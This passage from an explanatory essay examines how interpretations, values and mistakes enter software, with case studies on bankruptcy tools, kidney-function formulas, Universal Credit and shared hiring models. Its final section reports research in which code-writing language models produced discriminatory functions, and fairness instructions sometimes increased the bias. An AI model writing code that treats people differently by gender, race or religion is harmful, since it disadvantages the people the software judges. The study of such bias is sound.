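The teams handled "undue hardship" in very different ways. American courts have two main tests for it. Under the *Brunner* standard, debtors must prove that they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to pay. A more lenient standard lets the judge weigh the debtor's resources, expenses and any other relevant circumstances. Most federal appeals courts follow *Brunner*, but the First and Eighth Circuits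 follow the more lenient standard.

None of the nine teams of computer scientists recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left users to decide whether it applied to them. Two borrowed a definition from disability law that concerns hardship to employers. One computer scientist left hardship out, so the tool told everyone with a student loan that they would still have to repay it.

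All six law students saw the ambiguity. One refused to resolve it in software and sent users to a lawyer. The other five wrote tests stricter than the courts'. Several replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more lenient and allow for small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

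Altogether, six of the fifteen tools were plainly harsher than the law, and five of those six came from teams with a legal expert.

### Why adding a lawyer did not help

The law students were harsh because they thought a computer needed sharp categories, not because they disliked debtors, and so they looked for a version of the law that had such categories. One said of the wording in the *Brunner* standard that "we won't be able to code it", but six teams of computer scientists had coded an equally vague phrase by putting it in a question and letting a person answer. Such a question may be poor advice for someone who has never heard of *Brunner*, but it shows that the software did not require a poverty line.

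The law students also had trouble passing on what they knew. Only one of the six mixed teams produced a tool that handled the three kinds of debt correctly. Most of the law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partners to follow, and several forgot to include what should happen when someone had more than one debt. In one flowchart, the questions ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud. Several of these students had explained the law correctly aloud, so the mistake arose when they wrote it down.

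The computer scientists then treated the outline as final. When one law student said that the finished tool jumped to the wrong question, the partner replied that any problem was "with the questions", pointed at the outline, and changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing, perhaps because testing looked like the programmer's job.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each of the program's files did and ended up writing instructions in a form close to code, while the computer scientist asked about court cases that the law student had read aloud. One pair of computer scientists also got the structure right, without a lawyer. The partners disagreed about what the excerpt meant, so one of them looked up the citation and found an explanation from a consumer law organisation. In both teams, somebody checked what the other person had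 understood, and including someone with the right job title does not guarantee that this will happen.

With one success in nine and one in six, the experiment is far too small to show whether a legal expert makes a correct tool more or less likely. The teams were also inexperienced and worked for an afternoon. Escher and colleagues think these conditions resemble those at charities and hackathons, where volunteers build legal tools in a few hours. They warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of practice. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to assume that a lawyer's presence is enough to make a tool correct.

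Most participants were happy with their work, and 16 of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students were willing to put their tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Escher and colleagues then asked about using the tools in a busy court, where clerks without legal training would record the software's output as the official outcome. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists agreed to this, but none of the law students did. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused, including one from the mixed team whose tool was right.

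The West Point students were much warier of their own programs than the computer scientists in the bankruptcy study were of theirs, even though the students' programs dealt only with traffic. This may be because the students had to imagine driving past the sensor, whereas the computer scientists had to imagine helping a court with other people's debts. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove this, but it would be easy to ask any programmer to imagine both situations.

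### A value, a reading or a mistake?

Software can treat people badly even when its programmers neither wanted it to nor were indifferent. One of the bankruptcy tools mistakenly let fraudsters off if they took out a student loan. The team that wrote it did not think fraudsters deserved this. One member even said that it "doesn't seem right", but both went along with it because they thought that was what the text meant.

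A program can also contain an interpretation of the law, which is a choice between meanings that the law leaves open. Half of the mixed teams used only the *Brunner* standard. Whether that is a mistake or a fair interpretation depends on where the debtor lives. The code is correct for a debtor in New York, where courts follow *Brunner*, but it applies the wrong test in Boston, which is in the First Circuit.

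Escher and colleagues mention Robodebt, an Australian system that charged people with welfare debts they did not owe. Values shaped its haphazard design, which later assessments traced to an effort to be "tough on welfare" and save the government money. Its developers could have used standards that lawyers and state officials had put forward, but they preferred an efficient design that saved money.

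A value can also lead to mistakes that nobody intended. In Robodebt, the wish to be tough may have led to hurried development and too little testing, which would have let such mistakes through. The wish for a low price can have the same effect, as government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals so that they can bid lower.

The poverty line in the bankruptcy tools also mixes interpretation with the designers' values. The law students offered it as a reading of "minimal", but no court had required it, and they chose it because they valued a clear rule. Perhaps they would have chosen differently if they had noticed that this rule was costing debtors money. A threshold of twice the poverty line would have been just as clear and much more generous.

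Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a program reflects its designers' values. The Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled applications for public benefits, asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues take the case from *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron. The word appeared in no legal text and in none of the state's supplementary administrative materials, so the question was not an interpretation of the law. Somebody may have copied the word from an old form (like the field in the clinic's registration software), misunderstood a request, or thought that beggars deserved different treatment. The question alone does not show which explanation is correct, and applicants had to deal with it in any case.

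Asking the people who wrote a rule can help reveal why they wrote it. If they are shown the case of the woman whose tool never mentioned her student loan and say they didn't mean that to happen, the code contains a mistake. If they point to a court decision, they are defending an interpretation of the law, and if they say that borrowers ought to pay what they owe, they are defending a value. But people can give a respectable reason for a rule they adopted for a different reason, and the rule's author may have left by the time anyone asks. Finding out whether programmers' personal biases end up in their code requires a different kind of evidence.

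The distinction is useful because testing removes mistakes much better than it removes the other two. The team that wrote the tool would have found the error in minutes if it had tried the tool on somebody with all three kinds of debt and had known the right answers. Knowing the right answers is the hard part, because people who believe that a student loan wipes out a fraud debt will accept that result as correct. All fifteen teams tested their tools, but testing could not correct a belief like this.

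Testing cannot establish whether 30 seconds of speeding should count as one offence or 30, because there is no right answer to test against until somebody with authority gives one. Shay and her co-authors recommended that the body responsible for the law draft a specification and test the software rigorously. According to Robohub, they also called for a committee to set standards for automated enforcement, and for the code to be open to examination. At the same conference, the legal scholar Harry Surden noted that the tax program TurboTax already involves a lot of judgement, which the American tax authority accepts more or less without question.

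A written specification moves the decision about how to interpret a rule from a programmer to someone with the right to make it, and puts it where others can read it. If the council writes "one ticket for each unbroken run of readings above 60", a driver can at least complain to the council. When a programmer decides this alone, drivers have no reason to suspect that anyone made a choice, and the rule may stay in force for years.

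Another approach is to keep the code so close to the law that lawyers can compare the two. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language for the French tax code. The language is suited to mathematical proofs that a program is correct, and programmers who use it try to follow the law clause by clause. This should make it easier to spot a clause that somebody has left out or misread. It would probably have exposed the word "beggars", which had no corresponding clause. But the approach works best where legislators have written down the details, as they have for much of tax. A speed limit doesn't specify how many seconds of speeding make an offence, so a programmer who follows it faithfully still has to choose a number.

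## Why are values in software hard to remove?

A council that learned about the ten-second cutoff in its ticketing program could have a programmer change it the same afternoon. Finding the drivers who had already paid for two offences instead of one would take longer. If forty other towns had copied the program, each would need to hear about the problem and decide to fix it. American medicine took more than twenty years to drop the race adjustment from its kidney function formulas, and in 2025 hospitals were still looking for patients the adjustment had held back.

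### A multiplier for race

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. To measure it directly, clinicians infuse a chemical into the blood and track how quickly it leaves in the urine. A more practical method is to estimate the rate from a blood test for creatinine, a waste compound that builds up when the kidneys don't filter well. This estimate is called the eGFR, and a low value means the kidneys are filtering poorly.

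Creatinine can also vary for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. Some studies had found higher average levels in people who identified as Black, so the researchers who built the equations raised Black patients' results to avoid making their kidneys look worse than they were. The 1999 equation, MDRD, raised them by 21.2% and its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, by 15.9%, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

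This mattered most near a GFR of 20, the level at which people with advanced kidney disease in the United States can begin to collect waiting time for a transplant. Suppose a patient's blood test gives 18 before any adjustment for race. A white patient with that result qualifies. For a Black patient, the laboratory calculates 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, and the patient can't begin collecting waiting time until their kidneys get worse. The same happens to any Black patient whose unadjusted result is between 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) and 20.

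Kidney function can take a long time to decline through even that narrow range. In a group of Black patients with kidney disease, eGFR fell below 20 a median of 1.9 years earlier when calculated without the multiplier, according to *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*.

This delay could happen without anyone intending it, because the harm came from using the multiplier and the cut-off together. The researchers who chose the multiplier were trying to estimate GFR accurately, and a different body applied the cut-off of 20 to decide who could join a queue.

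### From the formula to the laboratory report

Laboratories in the United States and elsewhere adopted the equations. Before 2021, their reports typically listed two GFR values, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive. A doctor could apply the adjustment by reading the line that seemed to fit the patient, without holding any opinion about race and creatinine.

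The 1999 adjustment relied on some studies with few Black participants and on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). A doctor reading a report ten years later would have seen the two numbers but not the reasons behind them.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because an old choice can last another decade even after researchers re-examine it, if they only ask the original question. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* recounts how researchers developing the 2009 equation pooled data on 9,254 people from ten studies and checked the result on another 3,896. Race still helped to predict GFR, so they kept it. Their analysis could show that race was a useful predictor, but it couldn't show why, or whether hospitals should use it to decide when somebody starts waiting for a kidney.

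Staff may also defer to a computer's output. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) argues that the "aura of objectivity" around computer systems may strongly influence users, and that some users don't understand the output or have no power to depart from it. Hildebrandt does not measure how often this happens. With eGFR, a doctor could in principle have asked for a direct measurement, but first needed a reason to doubt the number, and nothing on the page marked it as different from the others.

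### Taking the multiplier out

In July 2020 the two main American kidney organisations set up a task force, which spent ten months comparing alternatives. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force recommended that every laboratory in the country immediately adopt a new equation, published in 2021, that does not use race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates for its own purposes from 27 July 2022.

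The ban did not correct the records of Black patients already on the list whose start dates were too late. So from 5 January 2023, the network required every kidney transplant programme to search its whole list for such patients and request a correction within a year (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*). Patients qualified if their recorded eGFR had been over 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or less without it. One woman who told her story to Good Morning America had been waiting since April 2019, and her start date was moved back to 2015.

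By June 2025, 21,119 patients were credited with extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years and the total was 51,061 years, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues summarised by HealthDay (2026). The average was about 2.4 years, so some patients must have gained far more than the median. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with no significant change for other candidates. During the study period, 7,484 of the patients with corrected times received a kidney.

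Fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Some had not known they had kidney disease until their kidneys failed, so they had no earlier result to correct. Khazanchi also suspects that some hospitals had more resources than others to search old records, which might belong to a different health system in another part of the country. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 patients were eligible, but 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results and nine had died.

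The correction also depends on race, which the new equation no longer uses. Only candidates registered as Black can receive extra time, so Poff's paper proposed that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race. A hospital that deleted race from its records could no longer find the people whom the old formula had delayed.

Some researchers think that removing the multiplier was a mistake. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured GFR. Williams also cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. The new equation also tends to slightly underestimate GFR in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else,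 according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of another blood test.

However, the study that found the 1.9-year delay compared both versions of the 2009 equation with directly measured GFR. Near the transplant cut-off, the version with the multiplier overestimated GFR, and the version without it was more accurate. An equation can be more accurate for the whole population but less accurate for the patients with most at stake. Choosing between the equations, like choosing a threshold, therefore means deciding whose errors matter more. Wider use of the other blood test, which measures a protein called cystatin C, might make this choice less important because its results do not depend on race.

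### When payday falls on a Saturday

Removing the multiplier required many organisations to act. Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit, had a single owner, the Department for Work and Pensions, but the department would not fix a fault it knew about.

Each month a computer calculates a claimant's benefit from the wages received during an "assessment period", a month-long period that starts on the same day of the month as the original claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods began on the last day of a month, which was also her payday. If that day fell on a weekend or bank holiday, her employer paid her early, and she could receive two wages in one period and none in the next. Someone with these dates had four periods without wages in 2018, though the job had not changed.

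Johnson's benefit swung between about £480 and more than £900 a month. The swings did not even out, because parents have a monthly work allowance, which is the amount they may earn before their benefit falls. In April 2020 the allowance was £292 for parents who also received help with housing costs, and every pound above it reduced the benefit by 63p. A parent who earns *w* pounds in each of two periods loses 0.63 × (*w* − 292) twice. If both wages are paid in one period, the parent loses 0.63 × (2*w* − 292) in that period and nothing in the other, which is 0.63 × 292, or about £184, more in total.

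The legal scholar Jed Meers, in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the loss from four such months at £1,168, or four full allowances. But the allowance is an amount of earnings, so the benefit lost is 63% of £1,168, or about £736. The same calculation with the 2018 allowance of £192 gives £484, close to the £500 a year that Johnson told the court she was losing.

Johnson and three other mothers took the government to court. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal heard why the department had not acted. Its lawyer accepted that the effect on the women was arbitrary and that no policy required it. But the department had spent £1.3 billion on the computer system by September 2018 and expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said a solution would require a version of the calculator "essentially rebuilt from scratch", costing at least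 £7.35 million. Another thought a calculator with adjustable assessment periods would cost many hundreds of millions. Staff could correct cases by hand, but each would take about an hour and a half.

The problem may have affected 85,000 claimants. Correcting each case once by hand would have taken 127,500 hours, which supports the department's objection to manual work. The £7.35 million cost of changing the software is a weaker objection, since it comes to about £86 per claimant, less than Johnson lost each time two wages fell in the same period. However, that figure was the department's lowest estimate and left out the cost of delaying the rest of the programme. An organisation can find almost any change too expensive when, as here, it has to pay for changing the software but claimants lose the money if it stays the same.

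Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded that the change was so difficult. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable, and the department had already amended the rules many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". The court ruled that no reasonable minister would have refused to solve the problem.

The department had also described the system as the product of deliberate choices, but its documents did not show that anyone had told the minister about early paydays or decided how to treat them. In 2012, officials had assured the minister that they could program the computer to notice large changes in earnings, but they never included this in the final system.

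Hildebrandt argues that written law adapts to new circumstances because judges can reinterpret its words, whereas code "freezes the future" because programmers have to settle the meaning in advance. In Johnson's case, a lower court tried to reinterpret regulations that said the calculation should be "based on" the wages received in a period, reading this as allowing adjustments. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading, partly because the regulations were meant to let a computer do the calculation without an official's judgement. The need to give the computer simple inputs had therefore narrowed the meaning of the law.

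The government changed the regulations with effect from 16 November 2020, less than five months after the ruling. The department could then move a wage payment into a different assessment period, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament. The women had begun their cases in April 2018, so persuading the department took far longer than changing the rules.

As with the kidney formula, the change applied only to the future. A hospital records assistant had received no Universal Credit for four periods in 2020 because of double wages, and the government argued that the court's ruling could not help her. The Upper Tribunal rejected this argument in *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) and told the government to decide her benefit again.

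Courts will not often force such changes. Lord Justice Underhill stressed that Johnson's case depended on its very particular circumstances. Meers describes a later, unsuccessful challenge to how the system calculates housing costs.

### Fields that other programs use

Claire Woods, another of the four women, had a discount on council tax (a local tax on homes) that depended on her Universal Credit award. When two of her wages were counted in the same monthly assessment period, the award shrank, and she lost the discount and had to pay twice as much council tax. The council's system may have worked correctly with the figure it received.

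To change what a database field means, engineers have to find every program that uses it, including programs that belong to other organisations. Changing only what people see on the screen is easier. In February 2014 Facebook, which had offered only "male" and "female", added a custom setting with 56 new gender options. According to Carleton University, Rena Bivens, who studied ten years of Facebook's software, found that the change affected only the user interface. In a summary for The Society Pages (2016), Bivens explains that the software misgendered users when it translated the new identities into data for storage.

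If the clinic from the earlier example did the same, its non-binary patients could answer truthfully, but the laboratory would still receive "male" or "female". The change might even make the old categories last longer, because patients who think the clinic has solved the problem will stop complaining.

Organisations do rebuild databases when they have no choice. Most American databases that recorded marriages allowed only a man and a woman, according to New America's *When Binary Code Won't Accommodate Nonbinary People*. When same-sex marriage became legal, their owners had to redesign them, a job engineers nicknamed "Y2gay". They could not put it off as too expensive because the law had changed, whereas Facebook's users had no comparable way to impose a deadline.

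### One supplier, many employers

Applicants who think an employer's software has treated them unfairly can apply somewhere else, but the next employer may use the same supplier. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of the employer's current staff from that of random people in its database, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. Each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

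Different companies shared 42 of the models, so some applicants could receive the same score from two employers. More often, the companies' models differed but used the same record of an applicant's gameplay. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so a poor performance affected their applications to other employers for most of a year.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If they had done so independently at that rate, only about 3% of these applicants would have been rejected everywhere (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation.

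Rejections could cluster like this without a shared supplier, because sensible employers tend to turn down the same weak candidates. To show that the pattern is distinctive, Bommasani and colleagues compared it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies' rejections looked statistically independent. But the researchers had written the applications to be about equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to reject the same ones. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the clustering came from the shared supplier.

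A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants were not hopeless candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, whether or not they had applied for those jobs. Each of the 939 people with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the simulation limited people to jobs like those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

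In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting people out of a whole field. Raghavan had helped develop the original worry in a 2021 paper with Kleinberg. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, that paper showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less consistent judgements would. The hiring data fit both positions, since they show what happened to pymetrics applicants but not what would have happened with 156 separate suppliers.

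When employers share a model, a bad choice built into it is harder for any one of them to remove, even if sharing does not increase the number of people rejected everywhere. An employer that drops a faulty model helps its own applicants, but the next company they apply to may still use it. The supplier could correct the model for everyone if someone showed the supplier what was wrong.

### Is code easier to correct than people?

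These cases give some support to Macnish's suggestion that prejudice may be easier to remove from code than from human operators. Nobody could send 939 people to 495 human interviewers, and the interviewers would not repeat their decisions exactly. The kidney multiplier was also an explicit number, so hospitals could recalculate an old result to see whether a patient should have qualified, and use the old reports, which listed two values, as proof. If thousands of doctors had each privately assumed that Black patients had healthier kidneys, nobody could have worked out how much waiting time each patient had lost.

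Combining results from different jobs can hide bias. An earlier analysis by researchers from pymetrics had combined all the jobs and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately and found that 10.62% of positions put Black applicants at a significant disadvantage, even though the company had tried to remove bias from every model. They could do this only because pymetrics had agreed to give them its data. Applicants don't have that access, and neither do employers that see only their own results.

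Code is easier to correct when one organisation controls it and has a reason to act, and when its records show who was affected. One department controlled Universal Credit from the start, but it had too little reason to act until it lost in court. Until then, discretion would have served Johnson better. An official working out her benefit by hand could have seen that the two wages were for different months and counted them separately that day. But other officials might have refused, so the outcome would have depended on which official handled the claim.

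A formula that many organisations have copied is hard to remove because each laboratory has to replace it, and they may not all choose the same replacement. American laboratories moved to the 2021 equation for estimating kidney function, while the European federation of laboratory medicine kept the 2009 one and stopped reporting separate values for Black patients. Two people with identical blood tests can now receive different estimates because they live on different continents.

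## Do authors' biases end up in the code they write?

Macnish warned that programmers' prejudices may end up in their code, but did not measure how often this happens. Measuring it requires many programmers to write the same program, and a way to separate the bias they introduce from the bias that comes from the data. In a 2019 experiment of this kind, researchers at Columbia University found that most of the bias came from the data, although the task gave the programmers few chances to act on any prejudice.

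### Four hundred engineers, one assignment

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers each write a program that predicts people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers worked with data from an international survey of adults who had taken a standardised maths test. Each program then predicted the scores of 20,000 other people, and the researchers compared the resulting 8.2 million predictions with the real scores.

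They assigned the engineers at random to one of four conditions:

| Data | Help |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None |
| Representative | None |
| Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short guide to correcting for unrepresentative data |

The unrepresentative data favoured people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. If a sample includes many men who did well on the test but few women who did, a program trained on it will learn to predict lower scores for women, even if its author would not.

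The researchers also audited the programs by giving them pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender. Any difference between a pair's two predictions had to come from how the program used gender.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers with representative data also spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote fairer programs than others.

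The engineers were about equally biased whatever their gender or ethnicity, but the researchers did find a difference in how similar the engineers' mistakes were. The result is easy to misread, and VentureBeat had to correct the headline and text of its report, whose web address still describes white men as "the worst at reducing AI bias".

The failure to find a difference is weaker evidence about Black and Latino engineers than about women. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or more than 100 people. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, about 20 people spread over four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between them and the other engineers.

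About 80% of the engineers were students at a machine learning bootcamp. They did the task as graded homework and had 1.2 years of work experience on average. The others were freelancers with almost four years' experience. In a company, colleagues might catch a bias that a student working alone would miss, or the team might be too rushed to look for it.

A bigger limitation is that the engineers did not choose what to predict, whom to test or what score would get an applicant the job. In the ticketing and bankruptcy experiments, the programmers' interpretations mattered because the instructions left such choices open. Here the goal was accurate predictions, so an engineer who thought women were bad at maths would have gained nothing by making them less accurate. The experiment is good evidence that prejudice can enter code without coming from its author, but it can't show what prejudiced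 authors do when they have more freedom.

The trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes a plan to compare "biased programmers" with "biased training data". It was posted five weeks after the listed start date and seven months before the listed end, so the researchers are unlikely to have picked the question to suit their results.

### What an implicit bias score measures

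The engineers took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) about gender and careers, which measures how quickly people sort names and words that appear on a screen one at a time. The person sorts each one by pressing one of two keys. In one round, men's names share a key with words about careers, and women's names share the other with words about family. In another round, the pairing is reversed. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds per word in the first round and 850 in the second finds it easier to put men with careers, and the score is based on this difference.

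People's fast associations can differ from their beliefs. Someone may link men with careers because most of the managers they have met were men, yet believe that more women should be managers. Writing a program also takes hours, which gives its author time to reject a first reaction.

The same person can also get noticeably different IAT scores on different days, which makes any real link between the scores and behaviour harder to detect. The IAT result from Columbia could therefore mean that implicit bias did not reach the code, or that the test measured it too roughly to tell.

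In a 2019 meta-analysis of several hundred experiments, Patrick Forscher and colleagues found little evidence that changing people's implicit associations changes their behaviour, as companies hope implicit bias training will do. The procedures could shift implicit scores, usually slightly, but these shifts did not lead to changes in behaviour. Most of the experiments used a single short session, so a long programme might do better. Still, lowering engineers' IAT scores looks like a doubtful way to make software fairer.

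### The programmer still chooses what to predict

A programmer with no prejudice can still determine whether bias in the data reaches the program. Rambachan and Roth (2020) show this in *Bias In, Bias Out?* with a model of police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. The officers notice things that nobody records, such as how nervous a person seems. They search a white pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband is at least *c*, the cost of a search. For African Americans the threshold is only *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the officers' prejudice.

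Suppose half the people in each group look nervous, and that 30% of nervous people and 10% of calm people carry contraband. The true rate is then 20% in both groups. If *c* is 0.25 and *τ* is 0.2, the officers search white people only when they look nervous, but they search every African American, because the threshold for them is 0.05. A programmer could use the resulting records in three ways:

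| What the program learns to predict | White people | African Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds contraband, using only people who were searched | 30% | 20% |
| The same, but counting everyone else as carrying nothing | 15% | 20% |
| Whether the officers search the person | 50% | 100% |

A program trained only on completed searches rates African Americans as the safer group. The officers' prejudice led them to search many calm African Americans who had nothing on them, which lowered the group's average. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal" and prove that, in their model, the more prejudiced the officers are, the more such a program favours the people they are prejudiced against. If the programmer fills in the missing results with zeros or trains the program to imitate the officers, the program inherits their prejudice instead.

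The proof assumes that the officers record search results honestly. If officers planted evidence on African Americans, the first program would be biased against them too. The proof also assumes that officers' judgments about who is carrying something are more accurate than predictions from the data. Still, the example shows why "biased data" is an incomplete explanation. Filling gaps with zeros can seem like routine tidying, and a programmer might do it without thinking about race.

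### Reminders and unread advice

The engineers who received a reminder about bias wrote more accurate programs, but Cowgill and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from lower variance rather than lower bias.

Suppose a woman's true score is 60. Four engineers without a reminder predict 40, 50, 60 and 70, and four engineers with one predict 52, 54, 56 and 58. Both sets of predictions average 55, which is 5 points too low, so the reminder has not reduced the bias against her. It has made the engineers more careful, as their predictions are much less scattered and the mean squared error (the average of the squared mistakes) is 30 instead of 150.

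Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow its advice. As a group, engineers given the guide wrote worse programs than those given only the reminder. Those who understood the guide may already have been more skilled, so their success does not prove that it would help everyone who followed it. A company could avoid the problem by having a specialist correct the data before any engineer receives it.

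### Why a mixed team can still help

Having both men and women on a team can help even if their programs are equally biased, because two people can be equally inaccurate and still make different mistakes. Cowgill and colleagues found that the errors of two male programmers were more likely to be correlated, meaning that they tended to overestimate and underestimate the same people. Averaging the predictions of a man and a woman therefore cancelled out more of the errors.

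Suppose the errors of two programs each have variance *s*² and that the correlation between them is *r*. The variance of the average of their predictions is

(*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²) / 4 = *s*²(1 + *r*) / 2.

If the errors in two men's programs have a correlation *r* of 0.8, averaging their results reduces the variance from *s*² to 0.9*s*². If *r* is 0.5 for a man and a woman, averaging reduces it to 0.75*s*². The variance for *n* programs is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*, so with these invented correlations, even ten men whose errors all correlate at 0.8 would have a variance of 0.82*s*², which is higher than the mixed pair's.

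The gain in accuracy from averaging two programs' predictions isn't evidence of less prejudice. If both programs predict scores for women that are 5 points too low on average, their average will also be 5 points too low. Averaging removes only the mistakes that people don't share, and team members who all learned from the same unrepresentative sample will share the most important mistake, which is the bias from that sample.

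The teams in this calculation were also hypothetical, since the engineers worked separately and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. Real teams usually write one program together, so they get the benefit only if members speak up when they disagree and the others listen. In the bankruptcy experiment, pairing a law student with a programmer often failed because they didn't do this.

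Colleagues may also undervalue some people's work. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025), in *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, used data from 60,000 mock interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated the quality of women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, even after the researchers controlled for an objective measure of quality. When evaluators judged the code without a live conversation, the gap disappeared, whether or not they knew the author's gender. This suggests that teams might benefit from having members write down their objections to a design before meeting to discuss it, though the study did not test that.

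People can also underestimate a group they belong to. In another experiment, employers assessed applicants for a programming job and expected the women to do worse, although the women's and men's actual performance did not differ significantly. Female employers held this belief most strongly.

### When the instructions leave a gap

Programmers' backgrounds may matter more when nobody has told them the right answer. To test this, researchers asked roughly 300 people to imagine they were programming a children's puzzle. A vertical line separated the letters A, E and F on the left from B, C, D and G on the right. The player had to place H on one side, and the program would reward the correct choice. The instructions deliberately did not say which side was correct.

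Some participants put H on the left because that side had fewer letters, or because H, like A, E and F, is made of straight lines. Others saw a sequence of one letter on the left, three on the right and two on the left, and expected the next four to go on the right. Psychology students were more likely to base their arguments on balance, and computer science students on sequence. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), and the researchers concluded that people pass their cultural background on to the programs they write.

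However, the two groups took slightly different surveys. The computer science students took theirs in a logic class and could choose from a list of ready-made explanations. The psychology students had to write their own, and only 58% of these were clear enough to classify, compared with 84% for the computer science students. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the survey. People from the arts were more drawn to the shapes of the letters than the other groups, but even they most often based their explanations on sequence, perhaps because they thought that was what programmers do.

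The researchers also tried to influence participants by telling some of them that a philosopher who loved "harmony and balance" had invented the puzzle. In this group, 43% of explanations were based on balance, compared with 28% among people who read a neutral version. This difference could have been chance, as the effects of the stories were not statistically significant.

The participants in this experiment wrote no code, and putting H on the wrong side harms no one. But they had to invent a rule, as the ticketing programmer did in choosing the ten-second cutoff when the client hadn't supplied one. The results fit the idea that an author's habits of thought matter most where the instructions don't specify what to do. They are also a reason to write better instructions, which may be easier than finding programmers whose habits don't affect their code.

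### When an AI model writes the code

Programmers now leave many of these gaps for AI models to fill, and the models can reproduce stereotypes from the text and code they were trained on. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models, given the same information about a man and a woman, wrote recommendation letters that described the man's initiative and the woman's warmth.

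In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) looked for the same thing in code by giving four models 343 tasks, such as completing a function that decides who is suitable for journalism. The prompt listed each person's degree subject and communication skills, but also gender, religion and other personal details. In one example of bias, the function accepted people with journalism degrees unless they were transgender. The researchers ran each program on imaginary people who differed in only one personal detail, much as the Columbia audit had done with gender, and counted the program as biased if its answer changed.

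They also tried telling the models to think step by step and "ensure fairness", and then added that the model was a fair and impartial developer. The table gives the share of working programs that were biased, and the race that each model tended to favour when race made a difference:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ensure fairness | Also told it was impartial | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
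| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.6% | 72.7% | 68.7% | Black |
| Codechat-bison | 40.1% | 55.5% | 49.1% | White |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.3% | 36.7% | 48.8% | Hispanic and Asian |
| CodeLlama 70B | 28.3% | 25.7% | 25.1% | Asian |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. They also don't measure how often bias appears in ordinary programming, because the prompts gave the models a list of personal details and asked them to pick out the relevant ones. A request for a function to sort invoices, for example, wouldn't include anyone's religion. The score counts differences by education and employment status, which were among the most common, as well as differences by race and gender.

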